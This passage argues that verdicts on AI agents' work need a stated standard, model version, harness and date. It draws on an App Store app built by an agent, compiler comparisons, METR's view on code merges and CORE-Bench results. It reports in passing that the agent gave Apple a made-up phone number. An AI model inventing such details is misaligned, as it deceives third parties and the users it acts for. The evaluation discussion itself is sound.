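Kapoor and colleagues' app shows why anyone judging an agent's work has to say what standard they are using. Apple approved the app, so the agent met the standard the researchers had chosen. But the app has a sound switch that does nothing, its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors, and the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number. A client who had paid for the app might well have rejected it. People disagreed about Anthropic's compiler for a similar reason, because some compared it with the work of earlier agents and others with production compilers.

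It is best to choose the standard before seeing the result. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators do this where feasible, and adds that no single accuracy threshold suits every use. The accuracy required depends on how serious the errors are, who suffers from them, whether they are reversible and what the alternatives are. An agent that is right 95% of the time may be accurate enough to draft documentation but not to delete customer records.

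Verdicts also need to state the model version and the harness, since Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one harness and 78% in another. They need a date too, even when the test stays the same. An agent with web access can find more answers each year, so Kapoor and colleagues warn that results from the same evaluation run a year later are no longer comparable. METR also expects that open-source maintainers might change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code, so a merge in 2028 could mean something different from a merge in 2025.

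In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code scored 95% on CORE-Bench after people corrected the grading by hand. The benchmark leaves out papers whose code takes 45 minutes or more to run, and it asks agents to reproduce only some of each paper's results. The score therefore does not settle the broader claim that AI can reproduce scientific papers, which the Princeton team had not yet tested.
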